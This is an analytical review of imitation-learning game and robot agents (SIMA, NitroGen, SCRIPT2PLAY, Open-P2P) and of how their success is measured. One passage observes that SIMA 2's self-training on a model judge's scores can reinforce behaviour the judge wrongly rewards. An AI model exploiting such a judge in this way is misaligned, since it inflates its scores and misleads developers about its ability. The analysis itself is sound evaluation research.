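They began with a toy version of the braking problem. The input consists of an obstacle signal, a brake light that shows whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. The right policy is to brake whenever there is an obstacle. The team trained small networks of different depths on correct behaviour only, then calculated

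$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle}).$$

A high score means the network brakes for obstacles and not for the light. Deeper networks reached high scores faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the task.

Both test inputs occur in the training data, but rarely. The obstacle is present without the light when it first appears, and the light is present without the obstacle just after the obstacle disappears. The data therefore contains enough information to tell the two cues apart, and the experiment tests how quickly the network learns to use it. If the light and the obstacle had always appeared together, depth alone would not lead the network to rely on the obstacle rather than the light.

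For the full-size test, the team trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a dataset of about 500 million frames (about 7,000 hours of play). They then randomly replaced some frames in recorded sequences with frames from a different scene in the same game, leaving the action history unchanged. Their causality score is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions before and after the swap. A policy that only copied its previous actions would score zero.

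The score generally rose with model size and with the amount of data, except at the smallest data size, 30 million frames. The standard deviation was on the order of $10^{-4}$, too small to affect the ranking of the models. For each model, Yue and colleagues used the checkpoint (saved version) with the lowest test loss. The choice of checkpoint affects the score, which keeps rising during training even after the model has started to overfit. At some intermediate checkpoints, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 30 million frames scores higher than the same model trained on 500 million frames. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model that relies more on the image does not always generalise better.

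The score is a reasonable test for copying, but calling it "causality" overstates what it measures. It rises whenever the predictions depend more on the image, whether on the enemy or on the background. A policy that braked in response to a visible brake light could score well. A more confident model may also show larger changes after a swap than a less confident one that uses the same cues.

The experiment does not test new games, because each replacement frame comes from the same game as the original. The team's tests of actual play also used only games in the training data: Doom, Quake, two Roblox games and two simple environments of the team's own. The evidence supports the claim that larger models trained on more data depend less on their action history in games they were trained on. This is narrower than the claim on the project page, where Yue and colleagues call scale a "practical,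 robust solution" to causal problems in game agents.

Another result from the same project suggests that better prediction scores don't always mean better play. The team pretrained a 600-million-parameter model on public videos, with actions guessed by an inverse-dynamics model, and then trained it on the labelled recordings. The videos provided about ten times as much material as the labelled data. The model's test loss was substantially lower than that of a version without pretraining. But human judges did not significantly prefer its play, and it scored 24 in the team's simple shooting game, compared with 28 for the other version.

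### What a demonstration leaves out

A policy that imitates its demonstrations perfectly may still fail in a new situation. If every recording of "go to the campfire" ends at a campfire with a tent beside it, a policy that goes to the tent fits the data equally well. Open-P2P's training data contains a subtler case, a Quake maze where the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Many annotators pressed the buttons while turning to go somewhere else, so the recorded presses barely stand out from ordinary movement.

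Goal-conditioned policies trained by cloning also have trouble when no training run connects the start to the goal, as *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) explains. Goal-conditioned cloning uses later states from a recording as goals, so one run provides many examples, but the start and goal of each example come from the same run. If one player walked from the farm to the bridge and another from the bridge to the castle, the recordings cover the whole route, but no example starts at the farm with the castle as its goal.

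Demonstrators who already know the answer also don't show how to search for it. A player who can see an entire maze walks straight to the exit. A policy that imitates this player can fit the training mazes by memorising the right turns, but it has to plan a route through each new maze. Zisselman and colleagues therefore hid information from the demonstrator in two Procgen games, Maze and Heist. In Heist, the player must also collect keys and open locks before reaching a gem.

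People recorded 20 successful runs on each of 200 levels. Some players saw the whole level, while a "blindfolded" group saw only the area immediately around the character, so they had to explore. The policies trained on each group's runs all received the full image and had a memory so that they could imitate a search. Both kinds of policy came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the policy trained on runs by players who saw the whole level got slightly worse as training continued, while the one trained on blindfolded runs kept improving.

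Blindfolded players averaged 51.6 steps per maze, compared with 28.6 for ordinary players, so their recordings contained more training examples. To check whether this explained the result, the team compared 2,000 blindfolded runs with 4,600 ordinary ones on 100 levels, so that both sets had about the same number of steps. The policy trained on the ordinary runs still overfitted.

The team also tried the idea with a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes. In one version, they added random noise to the demonstrators' camera images, trained on square and star-shaped pegs, and tested on those shapes and two new ones.

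| What the demonstrators saw | Square (trained) | Star (trained) | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy noise | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked out | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

With heavy noise, the demonstrators themselves succeeded only 58% of the time. Hiding too much information makes the demonstrations bad, and the right amount to hide depends on the task.

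Zisselman and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it has the form

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{gen} + \mathcal{E}_{opt} + \sqrt{\frac{I}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m)}{n}\right).$$

Here $H$ is the maximum length of a run, $m$ is the number of training tasks and $n$ is the number of demonstrations per task. The first two terms in the brackets are the expert's own errors and the errors left after training. $I$ measures how much information about the particular task goes into the expert's decisions. Reducing $I$ to a quarter halves the third term, as does using four times as many training tasks. The blindfold lowers $I$, but if it is too strict, the expert makes more errors.

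The proof assumes that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so it covers new mazes from the same generator but not a different game. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, and reducing that limit does not guarantee that the error itself falls.

The team kept the training method and the policy's inputs the same, so the experiments show that the demonstrators' behaviour matters, but it is less clear why. Blindfolded players run into dead ends and turn back, so their recordings also include examples of recovering from mistakes, much as DAgger's data does. Matching the number of steps does not remove this difference between the recordings, and it may explain why the blindfold helps. The robot results are consistent with this explanation, since the blindfold also improved performance on the shapes used in training, where the policy did not have to generalise to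 a new task.

The result is relevant to game agents because their demonstrators often know a great deal. Yue and colleagues hired experienced players, who may rarely need to search for a door in a game they know well. SCRIPT2PLAY's teachers read a target's exact position, so they can turn straight towards it even when it starts off screen. The policy then gets no example of looking around unless somebody writes a search into the script.

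### Cloning and reinforcement learning on new routes

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because the policy trains on the consequences of its own actions. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared it with behavior cloning in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. The agent sees the room in front of it, receives the distance and direction of a goal, and has to walk there. Both policies used the same recurrent architecture. The cloned policy trained on shortest paths from a planner, and the reinforcement learning policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm.

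Training used four scenes with 2,000 start-goal pairs in each. Song then tested both policies on pairs from training, on new pairs in the same scenes, and on 994 pairs in 14 new scenes. Song measured the success rate and SPL, which also accounts for route length. A successful 12-metre walk has an SPL of 0.83 if the shortest route was 10 metres.

On familiar pairs, cloning did better than PPO, scoring about 96% on both measures and leading by 13 points in SPL. On new pairs and in new scenes, PPO was better on both measures, and its success rate on new pairs in familiar scenes was 96.75%. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, cloning almost matched PPO in SPL on new pairs and scenes but remained well behind in success rate. Training on four scenes instead of one helped both methods in new scenes, but it made both, especially cloning, worse on new pairs in familiar scenes.

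Song's explanation is that PPO joins pieces of earlier attempts, including failed ones, into new routes, while cloning can only produce routes like the ones it was shown. The paper's equations give this hypothesis limited support. Joining pieces usually depends on temporal-difference learning, in which the estimated value of one state updates the estimate for the state before it. The paper's version of PPO instead evaluates each action using the total reward from the rest of the run.

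Compounding error is a simpler explanation. PPO trained in states that its own mistakes produced, while the cloned policy trained only on states along a shortest path. The cloned policy's success rate and SPL were equal, so whenever it reached the goal, it had taken the shortest route, as one would expect from a policy that gets lost as soon as it leaves the path. Adding a policy trained with DAgger would help to separate the two explanations, since it would also train on states its own mistakes produced, but without any reward.

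PPO also had a reward at each step based on the true distance to the goal, and it failed completely when Song removed this part of the reward. Commercial games rarely provide such a signal. The result is therefore good evidence that cloning on perfect demonstrations generalises poorly, but weaker evidence that a developer could fix this by switching methods.

Offline reinforcement learning, which adds rewards to a fixed set of recordings and trains without further play, does not easily solve this problem either. Mediratta and colleagues (2024) studied how well such methods generalise, with Procgen as one of their tests. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, cite that paper for the finding that current methods generalise poorly. One suspected reason was pessimism, the practice of deliberately assigning low values to actions missing from the data so that the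 policy avoids them.

Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is consistent across situations that call for the same behaviour. They trained a policy for a simulated two-jointed arm with its base at four positions on a circle, 90 degrees apart, and tested it around the whole circle. When the pessimism was the same at all four positions, performance at new positions stayed close to optimal, even with pessimism ten times the maximum reward, but when it differed between positions, performance fell as the pessimism increased. The most effective remedy was to train the policy to respond the same way to rotated versions of a situation. Researchers know exactly which situations are equivalent for a rotating arm, but nobody has a similar list for two commercial games.

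### Finding the cause in a large agent

None of these experiments used a large vision-language model. Song's policies and Open-P2P were trained from scratch, and the robot policy had only an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. A pretrained vision-language model might have less trouble with some of these problems. For example, if it already recognises a campfire in many settings, it may be less likely to depend on the tent next to it. But pretraining on text and images provides few examples of which key to press after walking into a wall, so it is less likely to prevent compounding error.

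Developers cannot tell from a success rate in a new game which of these problems an agent has, because all of them lower it. To narrow down the cause, they could record a person playing the game and measure how well the agent predicts that person's actions. If the predictions are already poor on the first few frames, the agent has probably misread the screen, the goal or the controls. If they are good but the agent still fails when it plays, compounding error and copying are more likely causes. Developers could then hide the person's previous actions from the agent to see whether its predictions get much worse, and start it from positions it reached in its own failed runs to see whether it can recover. The NitroGen team already had recordings of the games it left out of pretraining, so the prediction test would need no new data for that agent.

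## How a run is judged a success

Comparing an agent's predictions with a person's recorded actions doesn't require running the game and can help developers find out why the agent failed, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent plays. Abi Raad and colleagues tried this with SIMA, using recordings that were not in its training data. For all but the most basic skills, the log-probabilities that the agent gave to the recorded actions correlated at most weakly with its performance in play. Earlier projects had found much the same.

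One reason a policy with a lower average loss can succeed less often is that the average gives every decision the same weight. Suppose a run takes 70 decisions and only one matters, a jump over a gap. Policy A gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 every time, so its average loss is 0.105. Policy B gives it 0.999 everywhere except at the gap, where it gives the jump only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.067, so it predicts the demonstrator better overall. But if all other deviations are harmless, policy A gets across the gap in 90% of runs and policy B in 1%.

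Abi Raad and colleagues showed the agent a still image with an instruction such as "jump" and checked which key it pressed. This is a useful early test that doesn't require loading a game, but it doesn't reliably predict success on longer tasks. To measure that, developers have to let the agent play and then decide whether it succeeded.

### Game state and on-screen text

The most reliable method is to read the outcome from the game's internal state. For "lift the green cube", a program can check the cube's height. Abi Raad and colleagues score runs this way in the environments they built for research, and the SIMA Team does the same in Minecraft. Such programs can also detect mistakes. Many of SIMA's research tasks include distractor objects, and a run fails as soon as the agent interacts with one, even if it could still have completed the task. In other tests, a second instruction interrupts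 the first, and the agent has to switch.

A program of this kind checks only what its author thought of. If it tests whether there is wood in the inventory, it will also accept wood that the agent picked up by accident while running from an enemy. Liu and colleagues look for loopholes in their generated training games by running four players that should fail: one that does nothing, one that holds the forward key, one that presses random keys, and the scripted teacher pursuing the wrong target. If the first three succeed more than rarely, the coding agent can adjust the task's tolerances and repeat the audit, for up to three rounds. It can also adjust them when the teacher fails too often, so the exact definition of success in these games depends partly on what was needed to pass the audit. The same test would be useful for a benchmark, because it shows how much of a score an agent could earn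 without looking at the screen.

Commercial games rarely give outside programs access to their internal state. However, some display a message when the player collects a resource or enters a certain area, and optical character recognition (OCR) software can read it. Abi Raad and colleagues used OCR for *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, sometimes along with a check of which keys the agent had pressed. For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team extended automatic scoring to eight commercial games and added checks on pixel colours.

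Once written, an OCR check takes little effort to repeat and does not depend on a rater's opinion. But it works only for tasks that produce recognisable text on the screen. No game displays a message for "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", so a success rate based on OCR covers only some of the things a player might ask for. A message can also appear by accident, for example if an agent clicking through menus at random briefly opens the right one.

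### Human raters

If no program can check the outcome, people have to judge the run by watching a video of it. SIMA's judges had each played the game for at least 16 hours, and typically five of them rated each video. The SIMA Team also collects five independent ratings per video for SIMA 2, because raters do not always agree.

If each rater is right 80% of the time and the majority decides, five independent raters reach the right verdict about 94% of the time. The improvement is smaller if raters tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when the instruction is ambiguous or the camera was pointing away at the crucial moment. Abi Raad and colleagues ran each commercial-game task only once with each trained version of SIMA, so extra ratings make it clearer what happened in that run but do not show whether the agent would succeed again.

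Human scoring also depends on the instructions given to the raters. Abi Raad and colleagues asked their raters to be strict and to fail any run in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. More lenient instructions could lead to a higher success rate for the same videos.

Magne and colleagues also have people judge NitroGen's runs. Their tasks have clearly defined goal states, so raters should disagree less than they would over an instruction such as "look downhill". However, the paper does not report how many people rated each run or how often they agreed.

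### A model as the judge

When SIMA 2 trains itself in a new environment, Gemini scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The team calibrated the rubric by adjusting the prompt until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos in a small dataset.

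People's preferences between pairs of videos are a good test of whether the judge ranks videos correctly, but they cannot show whether 50 is the right threshold. Suppose three videos score 20, 45 and 70, and people agree with that order. If the agent completed the task in both the second and third videos, the ranking is correct but the judge wrongly marks the second as a failure. To check the threshold, the team would need to compare the judge's verdicts on individual runs with people's.

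A further difficulty in SIMA 2's self-training experiments is that the same kind of judge provides both the training signal and the final score. In one experiment, the original agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks. After several rounds of self-training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. But training on a judge's scores also reinforces behaviour that the judge rewards by mistake, so the scores can rise faster than the agent's ability.

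*SIMA 2* provides some evidence that does not depend on the judge. In a separate experiment, Gemini also chose the training tasks. People then instructed the trained agent step by step through *ASKA*'s technology tree, the sequence of things a player can build. The trained agent got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence that self-training taught it useful skills. The comparison with experienced players is less secure, because it relies only on Gemini's scores, and the rubric takes points off a person who wanders on the way to the goal.

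### Stricter rules

The SIMA Team made its automatic tests harder between its first agent and its second. In the earlier version, a run succeeded as soon as the software detected the right text on the screen. For many tasks, the text now has to stay there for several seconds, so an agent that opens the right menu and immediately closes it fails. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing, to test whether it recognises that it is done. The team also added many more sequences of instructions, in which the agent gets each instruction after completing the one before and must complete them all to succeed.

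SIMA 1 has a lower success rate on the new suite than on its original tests, although the agent itself is no worse. Comparing SIMA 1's 2024 results with SIMA 2's 2025 results is therefore partly a comparison of two tests. The fair comparison is in *SIMA 2*, where both agents take the new tests and SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often. The team changed the rules and added tasks at the same time, so the drop in SIMA 1's score does not show how much any one rule matters.

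Sequences can also exaggerate the difference between two agents. Suppose one agent completes 80% of single instructions and another completes 40%, and success on each instruction is independent of success on the others. Their success rates on sequences of three are then 51% and 6%, so the first agent's rate is eight times the second's rather than twice.

SIMA 2 also had more preparation for the new rules. Its training data included examples of standing still after completing a task, and its reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing automatic checks. Some of its lead on the automatic tests could therefore come from stopping at the right time, which is useful in an agent that takes instructions but is a different skill from finding wood. This is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because SIMA 2 also succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 on the human-rated tasks.

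### Time limits

An agent that wanders at random will reach many goals if it has enough time. With a 2% chance of bumping into the target each second, it would succeed in 6% of three-second runs and 70% of one-minute runs. Shorter time limits reduce the number of lucky successes, but they also make the test partly a measure of speed.

Some of the time limits in SIMA 2's tests are as short as three seconds, and experienced human players often ran out of time. Some were not paying attention at the start, and others had trouble with network delays or could not operate the menus as fluently as the agent. The SIMA Team therefore reports human performance both with and without the limits, and in combat it is substantially better without them. A person who needs five seconds for a three-second task still knows how to do it, so a claim that an agent is close to human level should specify which figure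 it uses.

### Pausing the game

Most games keep running while the agent computes its next action. *CombatVLA* (2025), a paper on a model for combat in 3D games, reports that agents built on very large models such as GPT-4o can take more than 60 or even 90 seconds to respond. SCRIPT2PLAY's laser bridge has a 14-second limit, so an agent that slow would run out of time before its first action.

Developers can make the agent faster or pause the game while it chooses an action. *Learning to play* (2025) takes the first approach, with a model designed to run in real time on a high-end consumer graphics card. Abi Raad and colleagues also test SIMA in games that do not pause. To deal with the remaining delay, they train the agent to predict actions slightly offset in time from the image it sees, and they use the same offset in testing.

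Magne and colleagues freeze the game while NitroGen computes, using software that intercepts the system clock the game relies on. Liu and colleagues also pause the game when they test SCRIPT2PLAY in Unreal Engine 5. Pausing lets researchers compare the choices of fast and slow models, but it removes any advantage from speed. Liu and colleagues designed SCRIPT2PLAY to act without writing out its reasoning, partly to reduce delay, so its lead over slower commercial models might be larger in real time. A paused score only indicates how well an agent could play alongside people if it were fast enough.

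Frequent pausing could also change the game itself, for example by disturbing its physics. Magne and colleagues tested this with recordings of people playing several games for five minutes each. They chose parts of the games without random events, such as unpredictable enemies, so the same inputs should produce the same result. They replayed the inputs from the same starting position, once in real time and once with frequent pauses of random length.

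Both replays visibly diverged from the recording after about one minute in games with continuous inputs, such as joystick movements, and after about three minutes in games that use only buttons. The timing was the same with and without pauses, so Magne and colleagues attribute the divergence to small errors that accumulate in any replay.

The result is good evidence that pausing does not noticeably disturb these games for the first minute or so. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, because once both replays have gone off course, a small additional effect of pausing would be hard to see. Some runs do last longer, since NitroGen's tasks can take a few minutes. The check also leaves out random events, and it cannot show how NitroGen would perform in real time, because the inputs in a replay are already fixed and NitroGen has nothing to compute.

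### Comparisons with human players

Whether a 34% success rate is good depends on the tasks. Abi Raad and colleagues report this rate for SIMA on a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*. People who had played the game for the project's data collection succeeded in 60% of their runs. A version of the agent trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 11%, which gives some idea of how often ordinary behaviour completes a task by chance or because the goal is obvious from the scene.

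The judges who rated the agents also rated the human players, without being told that they were rating human play. Some people failed because the rules were strict. For example, players told to recharge the mining beam failed because they opened the starship menu first. Disagreement between judges over ambiguous tasks may also put 100% out of reach. The human score of 60% is therefore a better reference point than a perfect score, but it does not mean that experienced players were unable to do the other 40% of the tasks.

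For games that SIMA 2 had never played, the SIMA Team compared it with people who were also new to them. The team recruited players who had general experience of video games but none of *ASKA* or Minecraft. They received written instructions on the main mechanics and controls, but no help with specific tasks. The team measured their first attempts because, after two or three tasks, they had learned too much to count as beginners. The players' success rate was roughly 32% on 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19% on 16 Minecraft tasks.

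*SIMA 2* concludes that the agent's initial ability in these games is approaching that of a person playing for the first time. It also warns against reading too much into a direct comparison, because people were more likely to fail by running out of time, while agents often failed because they explored poorly. A longer time limit would probably raise the human figures but might help the agent much less.

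The human figures come from subsets of the tasks, so a like-for-like comparison would need the agent's score on the same 16 or 25 tasks. With 16 equally weighted tasks, success or failure on a single task changes the average by about six percentage points. The figures also describe people who have not yet learned how the game works. An agent that matched them would be as good as a beginner in the first few minutes, and the beginner would soon overtake it unless it also learned during play.

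### Normalised scores

Many benchmarks report a score between 0 and 1 that is easy to mistake for a success rate. *OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a normalised score for its twelve games that measures how far the agent got. The table gives the definitions for the five games in which Liu and colleagues tested SCRIPT2PLAY, along with SCRIPT2PLAY's average score over five runs per game. Liu and colleagues also list scores for random play in three of the games.

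| Game | Normalised score | SCRIPT2PLAY | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObstacleRun3D | Distance covered ÷ distance to the finish | 0.374 | 0.000 |
| LastStand | Time survived ÷ maximum time | 0.436 | 0.088 |
| MonsterShoot | Damage dealt ÷ total health of the enemies | 0.972 | 0.008 |
| SceneEscape | Tasks completed ÷ total tasks | 0.420 | Not listed |
| CueChase | Triggers activated ÷ total triggers | 1.000 | Not listed |

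SCRIPT2PLAY's score of 0.374 in ObstacleRun3D means that it covered 37% of the course on average, not that it finished 37% of its runs. A finished run scores 1, and the scores of the five runs add up to 1.87, so at most one could have finished.

The agent almost certainly never reached the finish in the five runs of this game, so its success rate was 0% if success means reaching the finish. Liu and colleagues give a confidence interval (a range that reflects the uncertainty in the average) of 0.104 to 0.644. If one run had scored 1, the scores would have been so spread out that the standard formula would give an upper limit of at least 0.81. In CueChase, an average of 1.000 is possible only if the agent activated every trigger in every run, so the success rate was 100%.

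Partial credit is useful when tasks are so hard that no agent finishes, because a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails at the first obstacle from one that fails at the last. But the units differ between games, which makes averages hard to interpret. SCRIPT2PLAY's mean of 0.640 combines shares of distance, time, damage, tasks and triggers, so it is not the probability of any particular outcome.

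Zero also means different things in different games. A player who presses random keys in LastStand takes a while to fall off the platform, so random play earns 0.088. NitroGen's score of 0.100 in the tests by Lin and colleagues is barely higher, and Open-P2P's 0.063 is lower. One can correct for this by subtracting the random score and dividing by the remaining range:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{1 - \text{random}}.$$

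This gives NitroGen 0.013 in LastStand and SCRIPT2PLAY 0.382. The correction makes little difference in MonsterShoot or ObstacleRun3D, where random play earns almost nothing.

Other benchmarks compare agents with humans. *TowerMind* (2026), which tests language models in a tower-defence game, reports results relative to human experts. Random play scores 0.00 on its main measure at all five levels, but averages 0.24 on a second measure, the rate of valid actions. A model that scored 0.24 on both would therefore play better than random but choose valid actions no more often.

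Abi Raad and colleagues instead divide SIMA's performance in each environment by that of a specialist, an agent trained only on data from that environment. A relative score of 100% means that SIMA performs as well as the specialist. If the specialist completes 20% of the tasks, an agent that completes 30% has a relative score of 150%, even though it fails 70% of the tasks.

This matters for *Goat Simulator 3*, where an agent with no training on the game performed about as well as the specialist. The team had relatively little data for that game, so the specialist may have been weak. To prevent overfitting, they tested the specialist at regular intervals and kept the best version, which gave it an advantage but could not make up for the shortage of demonstrations. The result shows that training on other games helped about as much as training on the available data from this one. Readers would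 need the unnormalised success rates to know how well either agent could play it.

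## Following instructions that were not in the training data

An agent can complete the task in a new instruction without using the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. Cutting the carrot is the obvious thing to do, so an agent may do it whatever the instruction is. If the instruction happens to be "cut the carrot on the cutting board", the run counts as a success, even if no demonstrator received that instruction.

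A high success rate is not enough to show that an agent follows instructions, because the agent may be responding only to what the scene suggests. Researchers also need to know its language conditionality, the degree to which its behaviour depends on the instruction.

### Acting on the scene alone

Some of the clearest measurements come from robot arms, many of which now run on vision-language-action models. These are vision-language models trained further to output actions. SIMA 2 and SCRIPT2PLAY are models of the same type.

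Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three robot models on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves objects around. They ran each model with its usual instructions and again with none. They then wrote 50 new tasks for the same scenes and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had practised there. The table gives success rates.

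| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | No instruction, tasks that share one scene | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 69% of its tasks without any instruction. It completed only 10% in a group of ten tasks that share one scene, where little except the instruction indicates the goal. A policy that always did the same one of those ten tasks would get the same score.

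New instructions in familiar scenes mostly produced the old behaviour. π0.5's gripper touched the object named in the new instruction in 31% of runs, but the robot completed the task in only 13%, so even when it reached the right object, it failed more than half the time.

Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from one group of scenes. The average success rate on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. This suggests that the robot had been going to the familiar object, although a table with fewer objects is also easier to work at.

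This problem may be less severe in game agents, because players in an open-world game do many different things in the same place, whereas robot demonstrations often cover only a few tasks per scene. The robot results show that the effect can be very large, but they don't establish its size in any particular game agent.

### Tests that depend on the instruction

The simplest way to check whether an agent uses its instruction is to give it several different instructions from the same start state. In a kitchen, for example, evaluators could tell the agent to cut the carrot in one run, carry it to the sink in another and leave the room in a third. A policy that always cuts the carrot would have an average success rate of 33%. With $n$ instructions whose goals exclude each other, no policy that ignores the instruction can average more than $1/n$.

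Distractor objects have a similar effect within a single task. If the instruction is "lift the green cube" and there are also a red and a blue cube, an agent that picks one at random will be right a third of the time, but an agent that lifts every cube in turn will always reach the green one. This is why a run in SIMA's research environments fails as soon as the agent interacts with a distractor.

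*CAST* (2025), a project on robots that move around and handle objects, shows what distractors can reveal. A standard model could follow "move between the rows of chairs" simply by not bumping into anything. When several actions were plausible, such as putting an object in a pot or on a cloth, it often wavered between them. An otherwise identical model that was also trained on labels for other things the robot could have done in the same scene succeeded twice as often as the standard model when distractors were present.

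In some SIMA tests, a second instruction interrupts the first. The scene is almost the same just before and just after the switch, so an immediate change of direction is good evidence that the agent responded to the new instruction. These tests can also identify an agent that uses the instruction only to choose a routine at the start and then continues that routine after the instruction changes.

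A policy that has learned a shortcut can still pass many of these tests. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a paper on robot models, distinguishes acting on the scene alone from using the instruction to retrieve a familiar sequence of movements. Suppose the red marker was always on the left in training and the blue one always on the right. A policy that turns left whenever the instruction contains "red" would succeed with both instructions and fail without one, so it would appear to follow instructions. Swapping the markers would expose the shortcut.

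SCRIPT2PLAY's paired tasks guard against agents ignoring the instruction or memorising where each colour appears. In one shooting game, Liu and colleagues use the same scene for "shoot all red targets" and "shoot all blue targets". They also vary the layout between scenes and shuffle the colours of the two markers on the laser bridge, so a colour is not always in the same place.

These precautions apply to the training data, not to the public benchmarks on which the team reports its main results. In MonsterShoot, for example, a policy that shoots any monster it sees would probably score well without an instruction. A high score there is evidence that an agent can aim and shoot in a new engine, but only weak evidence that its actions depend on the instruction.

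### Taking the instruction away

Researchers can measure how much of an agent's score depends on language by comparing the agent with one that receives no instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with a version trained and tested without language. They used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the scores between the two agents and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. In every environment, this happened less than one time in a thousand.

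In *No Man's Sky*, SIMA had a success rate of 34%, compared with 11% for a version without language and 60% for experienced players. SIMA's rate was 57% of the human rate, but language closed only 47% of the gap between the version without language and the human players.

Abi Raad and colleagues trained the main agent three times but the version without language only once, which weakens the comparison. Still, the difference is so large that a lucky or unlucky training run is unlikely to explain all of it. The 11% is also an average over tasks as different as "walk forward" and "use the analysis visor to identify new animals". An agent without language could easily walk forward by chance, so for a particular instruction, the score without language on that task is more informative than the average.

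In a robot experiment in *LangForce* (2026), by contrast, a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. The test scenes and tasks were very similar to those in training, so the image was nearly always enough to identify the task. A success rate of 47.8% on this test is therefore almost no evidence that a model follows instructions.

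Removing the instruction only at test time, as Fang and colleagues did, avoids training another model. But an empty instruction is out of distribution for a model that was always given one. If the score stays high, the model must have been able to do the task from the scene alone. If the score collapses, as it did for π0, the model may have depended on language, or the empty input may have disrupted its behaviour.

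### Classifier-free guidance

Developers can also make an agent more responsive to instructions without further training. SIMA uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. At each step, the agent computes its raw scores for the possible actions twice, with and without the instruction. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{guided}}(a) = \ell(a \mid o, g) + \lambda\left[\ell(a \mid o, g) - \ell(a \mid o)\right].$$

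Here $\ell$ is an action's raw score before the softmax, $o$ and $g$ are the observation and the instruction as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent acts as usual.

Suppose the agent in the kitchen can only move towards the carrot or the door, and its instruction is "leave the kitchen".

| | Score for carrot | Score for door | Probability of moving towards the door |
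|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
| With the instruction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Guided, λ = 1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 83% |
| Guided, λ = 2 | −1.0 | 2.4 | 97% |

The instruction makes the agent more likely to go to the door, but not enough to overcome its habit of approaching the carrot. With $\lambda = 1$, the door's score rises by another 0.8 and the carrot's falls by another 1.0, so the agent usually leaves.

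Bayes' rule gives another way to understand the formula. If the two sets of scores come from one consistent probability model, the guided policy is

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\; p(g \mid a, o)^{1+\lambda}.$$

The first factor is the probability of the action given the scene alone. The second is the probability that the instruction was $g$, given the scene and the action, and it is high for actions that people take mostly when given that instruction. Without guidance, the second factor's exponent is 1. Guidance raises it, which gives the instruction more weight relative to the scene.

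SIMA's developers took the idea from an earlier Minecraft agent, *STEVE-1*. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built it by adapting a model pretrained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft play. Even after they trained the model to pursue goals, it often ignored them and played as before. They therefore hid the goal from it 10% of the time during further training, so that the same network could produce scores both with and without the goal. Guidance then improved its performance significantly.

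Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. It did noticeably worse without guidance but still significantly better than the version trained without language. This shows that SIMA had learned to use instructions and that guidance strengthened its existing response to them.

Guidance cannot help with an instruction that the network has not learned to respond to. If the scores are the same with and without the instruction, their difference is zero and $\lambda$ has no effect. Guidance can also amplify mistakes. Suppose an agent jumps over a gap 90% of the time without an instruction and 85% of the time with "go to the red marker". The jump is necessary in both cases, but with $\lambda = 2$ its probability falls to 69%.

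Fang and colleagues applied a version of guidance to their robot models. When a separately trained vision-only model supplied the comparison, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, while the rate at which it did the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Since the fall was much larger than the rise, guidance seems in many runs to have stopped the robot from doing the wrong task without enabling it to complete the right one.

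### New combinations and new words

Several years before SIMA, DeepMind tested agents on combinations of words withheld from training. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), its Interactive Agents Team recorded pairs of people in a simulated playroom, where one person gave an instruction and the other carried it out. According to human raters, a cloned agent without language completed fewer than 5% of the instructions, compared with 20% for a cloned agent with language, so the goal could rarely be inferred from the room alone.

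The team then chose a colour and an object at random, orange and duck, and removed all 23,000 episodes in which an orange duck was present, whether or not anyone mentioned it. They kept episodes with other orange objects and with ducks of other colours. After training, they asked the agent to lift an orange duck in a room that also contained ducks of other colours. In another test, they put a single orange duck in the room and asked what colour it was. The agent did almost as well on both tests as an agent trained on all the data.

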